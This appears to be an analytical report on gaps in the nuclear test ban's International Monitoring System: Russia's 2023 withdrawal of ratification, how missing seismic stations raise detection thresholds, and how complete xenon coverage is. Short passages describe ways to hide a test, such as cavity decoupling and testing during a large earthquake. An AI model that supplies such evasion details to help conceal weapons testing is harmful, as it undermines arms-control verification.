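President Vladimir Putin suggested withdrawing ratification on 5 October 2023. He argued that Russia should mirror the United States, which had signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. The lower house of parliament passed the bill by 415 votes to none on 18 October, according to Meduza's *State Duma unanimous in approving Russia’s revocation of its Comprehensive Nuclear Test* (2023). The upper house approved it a week later, and Putin signed it on 2 November. *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) notes that no state had done this before.

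Russia had ratified the treaty through a law of 2000 that also set out how it would cooperate with the monitoring system. The 2023 law removed the article on ratification but kept the provisions on cooperation, according to *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, an account by the anti-nuclear campaign group ICAN. Because the treaty was not in force, the withdrawal did not release Russia from any treaty duty to send data. Russia's facility agreement is a separate document, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Russia tried to end it. The main legal effect was on the treaty's entry into force, because the number of Annex 2 states that had ratified it fell from 36 to 35.

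Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov notified the UN of Russia's withdrawal of ratification in a letter, which appears in United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023). He confirmed that Russia remained a signatory and would continue to take part in the Preparatory Commission. The withdrawal took effect on 3 November.

On the same day, the foreign ministry said that Russia would continue its testing moratorium, but that a full-scale American test would "force us to act in the same way", according to TASS's *Russia intends to continue to comply with nuclear test moratorium*. In October, Putin had said he was not ready to say whether Russia needed to test.

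Lavrov did not mention the monitoring stations in his letter. The clearest version of Russia's promise about them comes second-hand, from Floyd, Zerbo's successor. He said on 19 October that Russia had stated it remained committed to operating all the stations on its territory and sharing their data with all states. Ryabkov came close to making this promise himself on 9 November, when he described Russia's nearly complete set of stations as proof of its "full commitment to the spirit and letter of the treaty" (TASS, *Russia has not withdrawn signature to CTBT*).

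The same deputy minister had called data sharing strictly voluntary in 2019. That is compatible with his promise to keep sending data, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the promise. If Russia still believes it may stop sending data whenever it likes, it could change that policy without notice.

### Station operation since the revocation

Within weeks of the vote, on 14 December 2023, the CTBTO announced that AS92, the auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk, was certified and sending data to Vienna. It was the last of Russia's 32 facilities to be completed. The Defence Ministry's Special Monitoring Service had worked on the project with the Secretariat for 13 years, using sensors from a Canadian company. A dispute over a tree-felling permit stopped construction in September 2021, and work resumed in May 2023.

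The contractors finished installing AS92 that August, before Putin had proposed the revocation, so the building work doesn't show how Russia behaved afterwards. The transmission is better evidence, because Russia could have left the station unconnected, as other hosts have done.

Russia has also continued to cooperate on maintenance. CTBTO's annual report for 2025 records a training programme in Dubna that spring for operators of Russia's seismic and infrasound stations. The Secretariat also had projects under way, which need the host's cooperation, to renew the primary seismic station at Norilsk (PS34) and two of the radionuclide stations that stopped sending data in 2019, Peleduy and Bilibino.

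Less encouragingly, the same report lists RN55, the radionuclide station at Norilsk, among the failed or failing stations for which the Secretariat made urgent purchases, though a breakdown does not indicate reluctance on Russia's part.

CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* announced a course in Dubna from 20 to 24 April 2026. The Secretariat planned it jointly with the Special Monitoring Service for the staff of all eight Russian radionuclide stations and the Russian laboratory. The agenda included authenticating data, resending stored measurements and restarting a station after a long outage. These are ordinary skills for an operator, but a station also needs them to recover its data after an interruption like that of 2019.

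None of this shows how much data the Russian stations deliver, but the network averages give a rough minimum. In 2024 the 73 certified particle stations had an average availability of 95.53%, so their combined losses were equivalent to about 3.3 stations sending nothing all year. Even if all those losses had been at Russia's eight certified stations, the eight would still have delivered about 59% of their data. The true figure is almost certainly much higher, since stations elsewhere also broke down.

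This minimum assumes that the published average gives each station equal weight. It rules out a general Russian cut-off of radionuclide data in 2024, but not a gap of several weeks at one or two stations, which would be enough to conceal another accident like the one at Nyonoksa. The average for primary seismic stations was about 88%, too low to set a useful minimum for Russia's stations. Comparing each station's daily records with the dates of Russian weapon tests would be a much better check.

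### Ratification as a guide to cooperation

Comparing Russia before and after it withdrew its ratification in November 2023 avoids many of the problems of comparing different countries, because the same ministry ran broadly the same stations under the same facility agreement in both periods. Ratification made no visible difference in this comparison. Russia very probably withheld data in 2019, when it was still a ratifier, and it continued to supply data after the withdrawal.

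But in August 2019 the stations were about to collect evidence about a secret weapon, whereas the public record since 2023 consists of certifications, training and repairs, which Russia also carried out in ordinary years when it was a ratifier. That record doesn't show what the Defence Ministry would do if another reactor blew up upwind of Dubna. Revoking ratification also changed Russia's status only slightly, because Russia kept its signature, its seat in Vienna and its domestic rules on cooperation. A state that also withdrew its signature might behave quite differently.

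Even without ratification, Russia has reasons to keep its stations running. The Commission helps to pay for them, and as a signatory Russia receives data from the rest of the world. Sharing its own stations' data also helps its diplomats to argue that Russia takes the test ban at least as seriously as the United States does.

Across all the host states, not having ratified does seem to be somewhat associated with gaps in monitoring. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan, none of which has ratified, are three of the 89 hosts but account for six of the 14 unbuilt stations that have a named host. China and Iran also had not ratified when their data stopped. But the United States has not ratified either, and it has completed more facilities than any other country. These numbers are small, and outsiders watch countries like China and Iran more closely than most, so an interruption in a friendly state may go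 unnoticed.

The claim that ratification predicts cooperation poorly is therefore too broad. A state that has stayed outside the treaty is more likely to leave a station unbuilt. Once a station is working, the Russian case suggests that the risk of the host cutting off data depends more on what the station could reveal about the host at that moment than on ratification. In August 2019 Russia was, by its own account, as free to switch off Ussuriysk and Kamchatka as the stations that went silent, but these two had nothing to detect and it left them on.

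## How missing stations raise the seismic detection threshold

A missing seismic station raises the detection threshold, the size of the smallest event that the network will reliably detect at a given place. How far it rises depends on whether other stations are near enough to compensate. *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002), by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, compared a finished network with the network of July 2001, when at least 14 of the 49 planned primary stations were sending no data. The gaps raised the threshold by only 0.06 magnitude units on average, but by 0.47 units in southwest Asia, the worst-affected area. The yield of the smallest detectable explosion was therefore about 20% larger on average and about four times as large in southwest Asia.

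CTBTO's *Seismic Network Detection Threshold in Flinn-Engdahl Seismic Regions* (2013) defines the threshold as the magnitude of the smallest event that has a specified probability of being detected and located. Most published maps use a 90% probability of detection by at least three stations.

### From ground noise to a detection

A station can detect an event only if its waves stand out from the constant background noise in the ground. The IDC's software filters each recording into frequency bands. In each band it divides the average amplitude over about one second by the average over roughly the preceding minute. The ratio needed for a detection at a typical single-site station ranges from 3.5 in the lowest bands to 6 in the highest, according to Coyne and colleagues.

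One unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in wave amplitude, so a signal three times as strong as the noise is about half a unit above it (log10(3) is 0.48). NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009) used this relationship to estimate station thresholds from ten years of IDC bulletins. Suppose a station records a magnitude 4.2 event at ten times the noise level. An event of magnitude 3.2 would have equalled the noise, so the station's threshold at that moment, set at three times the noise, was about 3.7.

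NORSAR applied this method to ARCES, an array in northern Norway, using earthquakes in a small area of China 56 degrees away (about 6,300 km). The average threshold was 3.55 when calculated only from events that ARCES had detected. This estimate was too low because the array detected small events only when noise was unusually low or the waves had travelled unusually well. Including the events it had missed raised the estimate to 3.67.

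A threshold is therefore not a sharp cut-off. NORSAR assumed that a station's threshold varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35 units. The probability of detecting an event of magnitude mb is then

p = Φ((mb − T) / 0.35),

where T is the station's average threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An event exactly at the average threshold has a 50% chance of detection. One that is 0.45 units larger has a 90% chance, so ARCES would reach 90% for that part of China at about magnitude 4.1.

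### What an array adds

To combine an array's recordings, the software shifts them in time until the signals line up, then adds them. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times larger. Noise that differs randomly from one sensor to the next partly cancels out, so it grows only by a factor of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √N.

Nine sensors can improve the signal-to-noise ratio threefold, lowering the detection threshold by 0.48 magnitude units, and 16 sensors can improve it fourfold, lowering the threshold by 0.6. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that the gain is smaller in practice. Sensors close together record some of the same noise, while signals at sensors far apart differ too much to add up cleanly. This mismatch is worst for the high-frequency waves from nearby events. NORSAR found that NOA, a very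 wide array in southern Norway, performed about half a magnitude unit worse for events within 20 degrees than for distant ones, after correcting for distance.

If the ground were equally quiet at each site, losing data from one of China's nine-sensor arrays at Hailar or Lanzhou would reduce sensitivity by up to half a magnitude unit more than losing data from Iran's single-site station PS21.

### Why one good station is not enough

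A good station detects tens or even hundreds of signals a day, most of them irrelevant to test-ban monitoring. The IDC has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Its rules effectively require at least two primary stations for an event to enter the automatic lists, and at least three for the bulletin that analysts review. Hydroacoustic and infrasound stations count toward these minimums, but auxiliary seismic stations do not, although their data can improve an event's location.

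The three-station requirement comes from a points system that gives arrays more weight. Coyne and colleagues list up to 1.8 points for the first compressional wave (P-wave) at an array: 1.0 for its arrival time and 0.4 each for its direction and its apparent speed across the array. A single-site station can contribute up to 1.4. An event needs 4.6 points to enter the reviewed bulletin. One array and two single-site stations can reach exactly 4.6, but three single-site stations can reach only 4.2 unless one of them also records a usable later wave. Losing an array can therefore keep an event out of the bulletin even when three other stations detect it.

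The same rules make some missing stations less important for detection. Neither China's four uncertified auxiliary stations nor Iran's two could have supplied a missing detection.

Now suppose that five stations would detect a particular event with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the network needs any three of them. Assume also that a detection at one station does not affect the chances at the others. The calculation is easiest if the best station is left until last:

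- The other four stations produce at least three detections with a probability of 0.507.
- They produce exactly two detections with a probability of 0.385. The best station then supplies the third in 95% of cases.
- The total is 0.507 + 0.95 × 0.385, or 0.87.

Without the best station, the probability falls to 0.51. Without the weakest station instead, it falls only to 0.83.

NORSAR's bell curve can convert these probabilities into a change in the threshold. With all five stations, an event would need to be 0.03 units larger to have a 90% chance of detection by three stations. Without the best station, it would need to be 0.30 units larger, so losing that station raises the threshold by 0.27 units. Losing the weakest station raises it by only 0.05 units.

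As a rule of thumb, the detection threshold at any location depends on the third-best station for that location. If one of the best three stops sending data, the fourth-best replaces it, and the threshold rises by roughly the difference between the third and the fourth, which is 0.29 units in this example. Where many stations are almost equally good, losing one barely raises the threshold.

The calculation is too optimistic when something affects several stations at once. A large earthquake, for example, can raise the noise across a continent, so several stations are likely to miss the same event.

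### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists usually relate magnitude to yield with an equation of the form mb = A + B log10(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons and A and B depend on the test site and the depth. For well-coupled explosions in hard rock, where seismic waves travel efficiently, a common version is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y).

Here "well-coupled" means the explosive is packed closely into the surrounding rock, so much of the shock passes into the ground. If the detection threshold rises by 0.3 magnitude units, the base-10 logarithm of the smallest detectable yield rises by 0.3 / 0.75, or 0.4, which makes that yield about 2.5 times larger.

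The equation needs adjusting for each region. In Nevada, waves weaken more quickly in the hot rock underground, so the same explosion produces a smaller magnitude and A is only 4.05. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by a US scientific advisory body, applies the Nevada relation to Iran and gives an A of 4.30 for Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. The table shows the resulting yields for well-coupled explosions, with B at 0.75.

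| Magnitude (mb) | Lop Nor, northern India, eastern Kazakhstan (A = 4.45) | Novaya Zemlya (A = 4.30) | Nevada, Iran (A = 4.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons | 1.8 kilotons | 4.0 kilotons |
| 4.0 | 250 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 860 tonnes |
| 3.8 | 140 tonnes | 220 tonnes | 460 tonnes |
| 3.5 | 54 tonnes | 86 tonnes | 180 tonnes |

If a network had the same magnitude threshold in Iran and western China, an explosion in Iran could therefore be more than three times as large as one in western China and still go undetected. The Semnan events of October 2024, at magnitudes 4.0 and 4.2, would have corresponded to about 0.9 and 1.6 kilotons if they had been well-coupled explosions.

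The relation is also unreliable for very small explosions. The slope of 0.75 comes mainly from tests above one kiloton, which testers buried more deeply as the yield increased. At a constant depth the slope is 1.0. The National Research Council uses that value below magnitude 4 because testers would probably not place a tiny explosion at the depth the usual relation implies. With this slope, a rise of 0.3 magnitude units only doubles the yield, but the estimated yields are higher. For magnitude 2.8, the council gives a range of about 6 to 25 tonnes, while the 0.75 relation with A at 4.45 gives 6.

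The relation also does not hold for every material or method of testing. Explosions in water or saturated clay produce much larger waves than the same yield in hard rock. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces much weaker waves, so this technique, known as decoupling, could help a state hide a test. The ideal cavity is a sphere, but Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities produced signals about five to ten times weaker, a reduction of 0.7 to 1.0 magnitude units.

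### What removal studies have found

NORSAR's 2002 comparison comes closest to directly measuring how much missing stations raise the detection threshold. NORSAR calculated the 90%, three-station threshold for a quiet period on 7 July 2001, when 35 primary stations were nominally operating but several sent no data. It then calculated the same threshold for all 49 stations with known locations, using data from a quiet period eight days earlier for the stations that were transmitting and assumed noise levels for the rest.

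The average loss was small because most of the sensitive arrays were already working. Northern Europe, North America and Australia had good coverage. The estimate of 0.47 units for southwest Asia depends partly on guesses about how quiet the unbuilt sites would be, and NORSAR acknowledged that these guesses introduced considerable uncertainty.

NORSAR's 2009 report includes a map of the 38 primary stations that were sending data in late 2007, and another of the improvement that the remaining 11 could bring. The Secretariat had certified 45 primary stations by the end of 2025, but the certified stations' average availability in 2024 was equivalent to only 39 or 40 stations transmitting all year. The working network may therefore have improved less since 2007 than the number of certified stations suggests, depending on which stations were not transmitting.

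The completed network in both NORSAR comparisons has 49 stations instead of 50, because PS20 has no location. Neither comparison can show how India's refusal affected the detection threshold, since PS20 is missing from both the completed and the incomplete network.

### Why the loss is regional

Distant stations can usually replace one another because seismic waves do not weaken greatly with distance between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from an event. A quiet station in Australia, for example, may replace one in Canada. But a distant station cannot replace one within about 1,600 km, which can detect smaller events, especially from high-frequency waves that fade before they reach other continents. The National Research Council estimates that these regional recordings have improved sensitivity by up to a factor of ten in many continental areas.

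Kitov writes that the finished network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, of any point on the continents. In places with exactly three, if one is missing, the third detection has to come from a station further away, where the signal from a small explosion may not rise above the noise.

How much a missing station raises the threshold also depends on the quality of its site. NORSAR's 2009 study ranked 42 primary stations by how well they detected distant events. ASAR, an array in central Australia, came first and PPT, in Tahiti, came last. They differed by almost two magnitude units, or a factor of about 90 in wave amplitude. Island stations often perform badly because of ocean noise.

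BGCA, a single-site station in the Central African Republic, ranked seventh among stations that were otherwise all arrays. It had sent no data since January 2003 because it was difficult to operate. NORSAR thought upgrading it to an array might make it the best station in the network. The numbers support this, because nine sensors could in theory improve its noise level by 0.48 units, more than enough to overtake ASAR. The absence of PS11, the country's unbuilt primary station, therefore probably raises the detection threshold more than a count of missing stations suggests, particularly for events in central Africa.

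#### Iran

PS21, listed under its station code THR, ranked 34th. It had results for fewer source areas than any other station, which fits its short record of transmission. NORSAR cautioned that a station that ranks poorly overall can still be important if few others cover the region. This probably applied to PS21 in 2001, when southwest Asia had the largest loss.

PS44 in Turkmenistan has since started sending data and is well placed to cover northern Iran. The loss in detection sensitivity in southwest Asia is therefore probably now less than 0.47 magnitude units, even if PS21 is still not transmitting. Even a small loss matters there because, given the region's geology, a threshold of magnitude 4.0 in Iran already corresponds to a well-coupled explosion of almost a kiloton.

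#### South Asia

PS20 and Pakistan's PS29 are both missing, so an explosion in South Asia would have at least two fewer stations nearby to detect it than the negotiators planned. The effect on detection depends on which stations would have been among the best three, and NORSAR's maps do not separate PS29's contribution from those of the other missing stations. Geology helps offset the loss in northern India, where seismic waves travel efficiently and an explosion of only about 250 tonnes produces a magnitude 4.0 event.

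#### China

China's two primary arrays, Lanzhou and Hailar, are not in NORSAR's ranking because China did not start sending data until 2014. The interruption in their data in 2018 and 2019 probably had little effect on the network's ability to detect an explosion at Lop Nor, because the array at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, third in the ranking, is closer to the test site. Makanchi is about 760 km away, while Lanzhou is about 1,450 km away and Hailar more than 2,500 km. Losing Hailar would matter more for detection in north-eastern China.

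Even with good stations nearby, the IDC misses many small events in the region. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events that the reviewed bulletin recorded between 2003 and 2025 in a wide area around Lop Nor. Earthquakes normally become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, but the bulletin's count fell short of this pattern below about magnitude 4.0. That is higher than most estimates of the detection threshold, but the figure covers a large area and more than two decades, including years when fewer stations were working.

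### Location and identification

A missing station often makes an event harder to locate, or to identify as an explosion, even when the remaining stations can still detect it. Three detections may be enough to show that something happened, but they give analysts little other information.

To locate an event, analysts must determine its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. Three arrival times are not enough to determine four unknowns, so analysts must also use direction measurements from arrays or assume a depth. The estimate is most accurate when stations surround the event. If all the stations are on one side, a small timing error can move the estimated location a long way towards or away from them. Lanzhou is more useful than its distance from Lop Nor suggests, because it lies south-east of the test site while Makanchi lies north-west of it.

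A network that has lost a key station might still detect a test but locate it too imprecisely for inspectors to search the whole area where it could have happened. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius. The National Research Council reports that analysts can locate small events in Eurasia to within an area of that size if they have good models of how regional waves travel.

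Telling an explosion from an earthquake depends on nearby stations even more than detecting the event does. For large events, analysts can compare body waves with surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers, because a shallow earthquake produces larger surface waves than an explosion of the same body-wave magnitude. Surface waves from a small event may be too weak to distinguish from noise. Analysts then compare its high-frequency compressional and shear waves, which distant stations rarely record.

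If a very good station is close to the event and shear waves travel well, one or two stations may be enough to identify an explosion too small for three stations to detect. In such places the identification threshold can be the same as the detection threshold, or even lower, but identification may depend largely on a single station. In the Middle East, however, shear waves weaken more quickly than compressional waves, so identifying an event usually requires a stronger signal than detecting it.

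### How the threshold changes from hour to hour

A map of detection capability shows average conditions. Actual capability varies, and *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (Kværna, 2019) lists seasonal changes in background noise and the long train of waves after a large earthquake among the causes.

NORSAR measured how an earthquake near the coast of Peru on 7 July 2001 affected the detection threshold. Shortly after the earthquake began, the threshold had risen by more than one magnitude unit across South America and neighbouring areas, and by 1.9 units close to the epicentre. Such effects can last for tens of minutes. A state could not predict an earthquake, but it could keep a device ready and test when one occurred. More stations at varied distances help to limit the loss of detection, and stations near the test can still pick out its high-frequency signals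 from the earthquake's lower-frequency waves.

NORSAR developed threshold monitoring to track these changes. The method continuously calculates the largest event that could have occurred at a place without standing out in the data, rather than determining whether an event took place. It might show, for example, that any event at a test site between noon and one o'clock must have been smaller than magnitude 3.2. According to Kværna, a version at the IDC has for several years provided hourly averages of the three-station threshold and the worst value within each hour. Such records are much more useful than annual availability figures for judging whether a test could have gone undetected because a station was sending no data.

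Analysts can also tune the method to a single site. NORSAR's *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002) used 23 stations and arrays, some of them outside the IMS, calibrated with recordings of past Chinese nuclear tests. The researchers then scaled recordings of four earlier events at or near the site down to magnitudes 3.0 and 3.5 and inserted them into a day of real data. The method flagged six of the eight artificial events, and an analyst could clearly see the other two. Individual arrays had thresholds of about magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, while the combined network reached about 3.0.

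This result shows what good calibration could achieve, but it does not describe the IDC's normal performance. The researchers knew where to look, and many of the stations could be calibrated against only one or two past explosions. On some days an analyst would also have had to check 10 to 15 peaks to find every event of interest.

Waveform cross-correlation can also detect small events, by searching for signals that closely match an earlier recording from almost the same place. Kitov cites research suggesting that it can lower the threshold by as much as a factor of ten. In trials that analysts reviewed, it added 50% to 70% more events to the IDC's bulletin. But it needs an earlier recording from the same station. If a host stops sending a station's data for several years, analysts can therefore do less with that station even after the data resumes, unless the host supplies the missing recordings.

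### The Secretariat's figure of 500 tonnes

Floyd (2026), in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*, puts the network's 500-tonne capability at about 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Five hundred tonnes is half the one-kiloton explosion that negotiators used as an illustration when designing the network. Other estimates are much lower, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Magnitude | Approximate yield if well coupled |
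|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd, 2026 | The IMS worldwide | Not stated | 500 tonnes |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Global monitoring from distant stations | 3.8 | 200 tonnes |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Regional monitoring of countries of concern to the United States | 2.8 | 20 tonnes |
| National Research Council, 2012 | Monitoring close to a test site | 2.2 | 5 tonnes |
| NORSAR, 2002 | Lop Nor, using calibrated stations inside and outside the IMS | About 3.0 | 12 to 35 tonnes |

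The last yield comes from the relation for Lop Nor, with slopes of 0.75 and 1.0 and A at 4.45.

Much of the difference between 500 and 200 tonnes could come from converting magnitude to explosive yield. A magnitude of 3.8 corresponds to about 140 tonnes where seismic waves travel efficiently, but to about 460 tonnes in Iran or Nevada. The council's estimate and Floyd's could therefore reflect nearly the same seismic performance. A global threshold also has to hold where coverage is worst, including parts of the southern hemisphere with few stations, and the Secretariat has good reason to leave a margin for outages.

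The estimates of 20 and 5 tonnes assume much better access. The 20-tonne regional estimate depends on stations within about 1,600 km and does not describe the IMS alone. Detecting explosions as small as 5 tonnes at a test site would require instruments close to the site, which the host country might allow under a special transparency agreement. A country that won't accept the stations already allotted to it is unlikely to accept these instruments.

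A network with a 500-tonne threshold could still detect a 400-tonne explosion. In the five-station example, the chance of detection by three stations falls from 90% to 10% when the event is about half a magnitude unit smaller, which means a yield between a fifth and a third as large. The National Academies, the council's parent body, used the 10% level to consider what a state would need to do to hide a test. They concluded that a state testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep the yield below one kiloton, even with a fully decoupled explosion.

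## Missing radionuclide and infrasound stations

Seismic stations can show that an explosion took place, but not that it was nuclear. "To a seismologist, chemical and nuclear explosions look identical," said Harry Miley, a physicist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, in Newswise's *Was that explosion chemical or nuclear*. This hardly matters for a very large underground explosion, because nobody is likely to bury tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical explosive. Near the bottom of the network's range it is a serious problem, because an explosion of a few hundred tonnes could be a mining blast. A state could also set off chemical explosives and claim a nuclear test.

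Proof of a nuclear explosion has to come from the radioactive atoms it creates, called fission products. Of the 80 radionuclide stations, 73 are certified to collect these as particles, but noble-gas systems matter more for detecting underground tests. According to CTBTO, the Secretariat had installed 32 of the 40 planned noble-gas systems by the end of 2025. It had certified 26, only one more than *Impact of Environmental Backgrounds on Atmospheric Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (Eslinger and colleagues, 2023) reported for the start of 2021.

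### From a buried explosion to an air sample

The most useful gas is xenon-133. It doesn't react with the surrounding rock, and its half-life of 5.24 days is long enough for it to cross an ocean. Schoeppner and Plastino (2014), in *Determination of the Global Coverage of the IMS Xenon-133 Component*, estimate that a one-kiloton explosion immediately produces about 10^13 becquerels (Bq) of xenon-133, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Other fission products then decay into xenon-133, and its activity peaks at about 10^16 Bq between a day and a week later. A release of 10^14 Bq, or 1% of that peak, is a common assumption in coverage studies.

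Real releases vary widely. At Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, instruments detected xenon after just over 40% of underground tests. North Korea's 2006 test, of about one kiloton, left traces at Yellowknife in northern Canada. Its 2009 test was larger, and the nearest downwind station, Takasaki in Japan, was working this time, but no IMS station detected any noble gas. After the 2013 test, gas was not detected until about six weeks later. Schoeppner and Plastino conclude that underground containment probably mattered more in these cases than the weather or the instruments.

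If gas does escape, the wind dilutes it. Suppose 10^14 Bq leaks out and each cubic metre of air at a distant station contains one part in 10^17 of the release, which is within the typical range. Without decay, the concentration would be 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre (mBq/m³). Decay over a ten-day journey would reduce this to 0.27 mBq/m³. Eslinger and colleagues give detection limits of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.5 mBq/m³ for the three older types of noble-gas system, so two of the three would detect this plume.

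Radionuclide results also arrive late. Moring (2021), in *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*, expects a plume to take days or weeks to reach a station, which then collects each noble-gas sample over 12 to 24 hours.

### Telling a test from a medical-isotope plant

Nuclear reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so finding it in a sample does not prove that a test took place. Schoeppner and Plastino found that a typical isotope plant emitted about as much as all the world's power reactors combined. The plant at Chalk River in Canada released about 10^16 Bq in 2010, so it took less than four days to release the 10^14 Bq assumed for a leaking test.

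Liu, Kunkle and colleagues confirm in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* that nuclear facilities cause most of the unusual readings. To distinguish these readings from possible tests, analysts compare different forms of xenon, whose proportions depend on the source and change over time. According to Eslinger and colleagues, the xenon-133 detected after North Korea's 2013 test would have been indistinguishable from the industrial background if the stations had not also detected xenon-131m.

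The comparison is not always conclusive. In May 2010, several IMS stations in Asia detected fission products, and years later scientists still disagreed about whether they came from a North Korean test, an accident or something else.

Detecting both radioactive particles and gas gives stronger evidence of a nuclear test than detecting gas alone. *Examining the potential for detecting simultaneous noble gas and aerosol samples* (2024) simulated 844 releases from underground tests that leaked up to 1% of their fission products. The chance that the network would detect both xenon and at least one kind of radioactive particle ranged from 15% to 86%, depending on how the explosion vented. The network's laboratories could improve those odds by remeasuring filters with more sensitive detectors, which Eslinger and colleagues say can lower the detection limit for iodine-131 about tenfold.

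Better measurements of the ordinary background would also help. The Secretariat operated three transportable xenon systems in Japan in 2025 for this purpose.

### How much the planned network would detect

Network coverage is the probability that at least one station detects a given release within a given time. Researchers estimate it by simulating releases worldwide with a year of recorded weather data and calculating the share that at least one station would detect. The table compares results for xenon-133.

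| Study | Stations | Release | Time limit | Coverage, ignoring industrial xenon | Coverage, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeppner and Plastino, whole globe | 39 | 10^14 Bq on land, 10^16 Bq at sea | 14 days | 78% | 76% |
| Schoeppner and Plastino, land only | 39 | 10^14 Bq | 14 days | 64% | 60% |
| Eslinger and colleagues, whole globe | 39 | 10^14 Bq | 10 days | 59% | 49% |
| Eslinger and colleagues, whole globe | 79 | 10^14 Bq | 10 days | 77% | 71% |

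The models use 39 stations because the fortieth noble-gas system has no location. Schoeppner and Plastino report that it was meant for India. This supports the inference, based on the order of the treaty's list, that RN35 was an Indian station. The 79-station network would have a noble-gas system at every radionuclide station with a known location. The treaty allows this expansion only after it enters into force.

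The 76% figure is too optimistic for a secret underground test because it assumes that explosions at sea, which covers 71% of the globe, release a hundred times as much xenon. The land figure of 60% is more relevant. Eslinger and colleagues arrive at 49% partly because they allow less time and set a stricter test for an unusual reading, which must exceed 95% of the background at that station. Coverage also depends heavily on the size of the leak. For a leak of 10^13 Bq, coverage with 39 stations falls to about 20% once industrial xenon is included.

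More sensitive instruments would recover some of this. Eslinger and Miley (2022) calculate in *Projected Network Performance for Next-Generation Xenon Monitoring Systems* that new equipment at 39 stations would raise coverage from 60% to 70% for a release of 3 × 10^14 Bq. The Secretariat installed five such systems in 2025. Better equipment cannot detect a plume that does not reach a station, and in Schoeppner and Plastino's simulation, 13% of releases worldwide, and 6% of those on land, reached none of the 39 stations within two weeks.

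### What today's smaller network would detect

All these figures assume that every planned station works. The models include 39 noble-gas systems, but only 26 are certified, and their average availability in 2024 was equivalent to about 23 systems running all year.

The results for 39 stations put rough limits on what 26 could detect. With industrial xenon included, the 39 stations detect 49% of releases of 10^14 Bq, and an average of 0.72 stations detect each release. Because a release detected by two or more stations counts at least twice toward that average, at least 26% of all releases (twice 0.49, minus 0.72) must be detected by exactly one station. That is more than half of the releases the network detects.

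If that one station is missing, the network misses the release. Averaged over the 39 stations, removing one at random therefore lowers global coverage by at least 0.7 percentage points. Each further removal lowers average coverage by at least as much, because fewer stations remain that could detect the same release. Removing 13 would therefore reduce average coverage from 49% to 41% or less, though not below 33%, two thirds of the original. If all 32 installed systems supply usable data, the range is 41% to 45%. The real gaps are not random, so true coverage could fall outside these ranges, and outages would lower it further.

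The seven uncertified particle stations probably matter less. Eslinger and colleagues simulated a release of 10^15 Bq of barium-140, a fission product that is a good sign of an atmospheric explosion. Coverage was 79% with 79 stations and 64% with 39, a loss of about 0.4 percentage points per station. At that rate, seven missing stations would reduce coverage by less than three points.

### Where the gaps are widest

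Coverage is weakest near the equator, even with all 39 noble-gas stations. Winds there are often light, and air can stay trapped in the tropics for long periods. Schoeppner and Plastino found that in parts of equatorial South America, Africa and India, the network would detect a leaking underground test at most about a quarter of the time. They recommend adding stations there, because the planners spaced the network fairly evenly around the globe without allowing for these wind patterns.

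Several of the unbuilt radionuclide stations would have been in or near these weak areas. RN12 is assigned to Recife in north-eastern Brazil and RN25 to Ethiopia, and RN35 was to be in India. The sites for RN36 in Iran and RN41 in Libya are further north. The other two sites, Marion Island in the southern Indian Ocean (RN62) and Halley in Antarctica (RN69), are far from any likely test site, so the absence of stations there probably matters less.

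*An investigation on the 133Xe global network coverage* (Abdollahnejad, Rezaei Ochbelagh and Azadi, 2021) is the closest thing to a removal study for xenon. It compared the stations then operating with the complete network. North America already had reliably high coverage. Completing the network would extend that level of coverage to the middle of the northern hemisphere and the western part of the southern hemisphere, but would make almost no difference in a small area of the eastern Pacific.

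Poor coverage also has causes other than missing stations. Schoeppner and Plastino's list of Annex 2 states with large areas below 50% coverage includes six of the nine keeping the treaty out of force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States. Weather is the cause in most cases, but industrial xenon contributes in the United States. Schoeppner and Plastino worry that such gaps give governments an argument against ratifying.

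Industrial xenon releases also vastly reduce the value of some working stations, according to Miley and Eslinger's *Impact of Industrial Nuclear Emissions on Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023). At Dubna, one of the Russian stations that went silent in 2019, the modelled background is so high that xenon would have to reach about 50 mBq/m³, a hundred times the instrument's detection limit, to count as unusual. The Secretariat would gain more by completing a system somewhere with less background xenon than by completing one at Dubna, though either would add one to the certified total.

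### Why losing one station can cost so much

Seismic waves spread in all directions, so another station can often replace a missing one. A missing radionuclide station is harder to replace because the wind carries the plume, and a sampler a few hundred kilometres to one side may collect nothing. Several seismic stations must detect an event before it enters the reviewed bulletin, whereas a single detection counts as success in the coverage figures for xenon.

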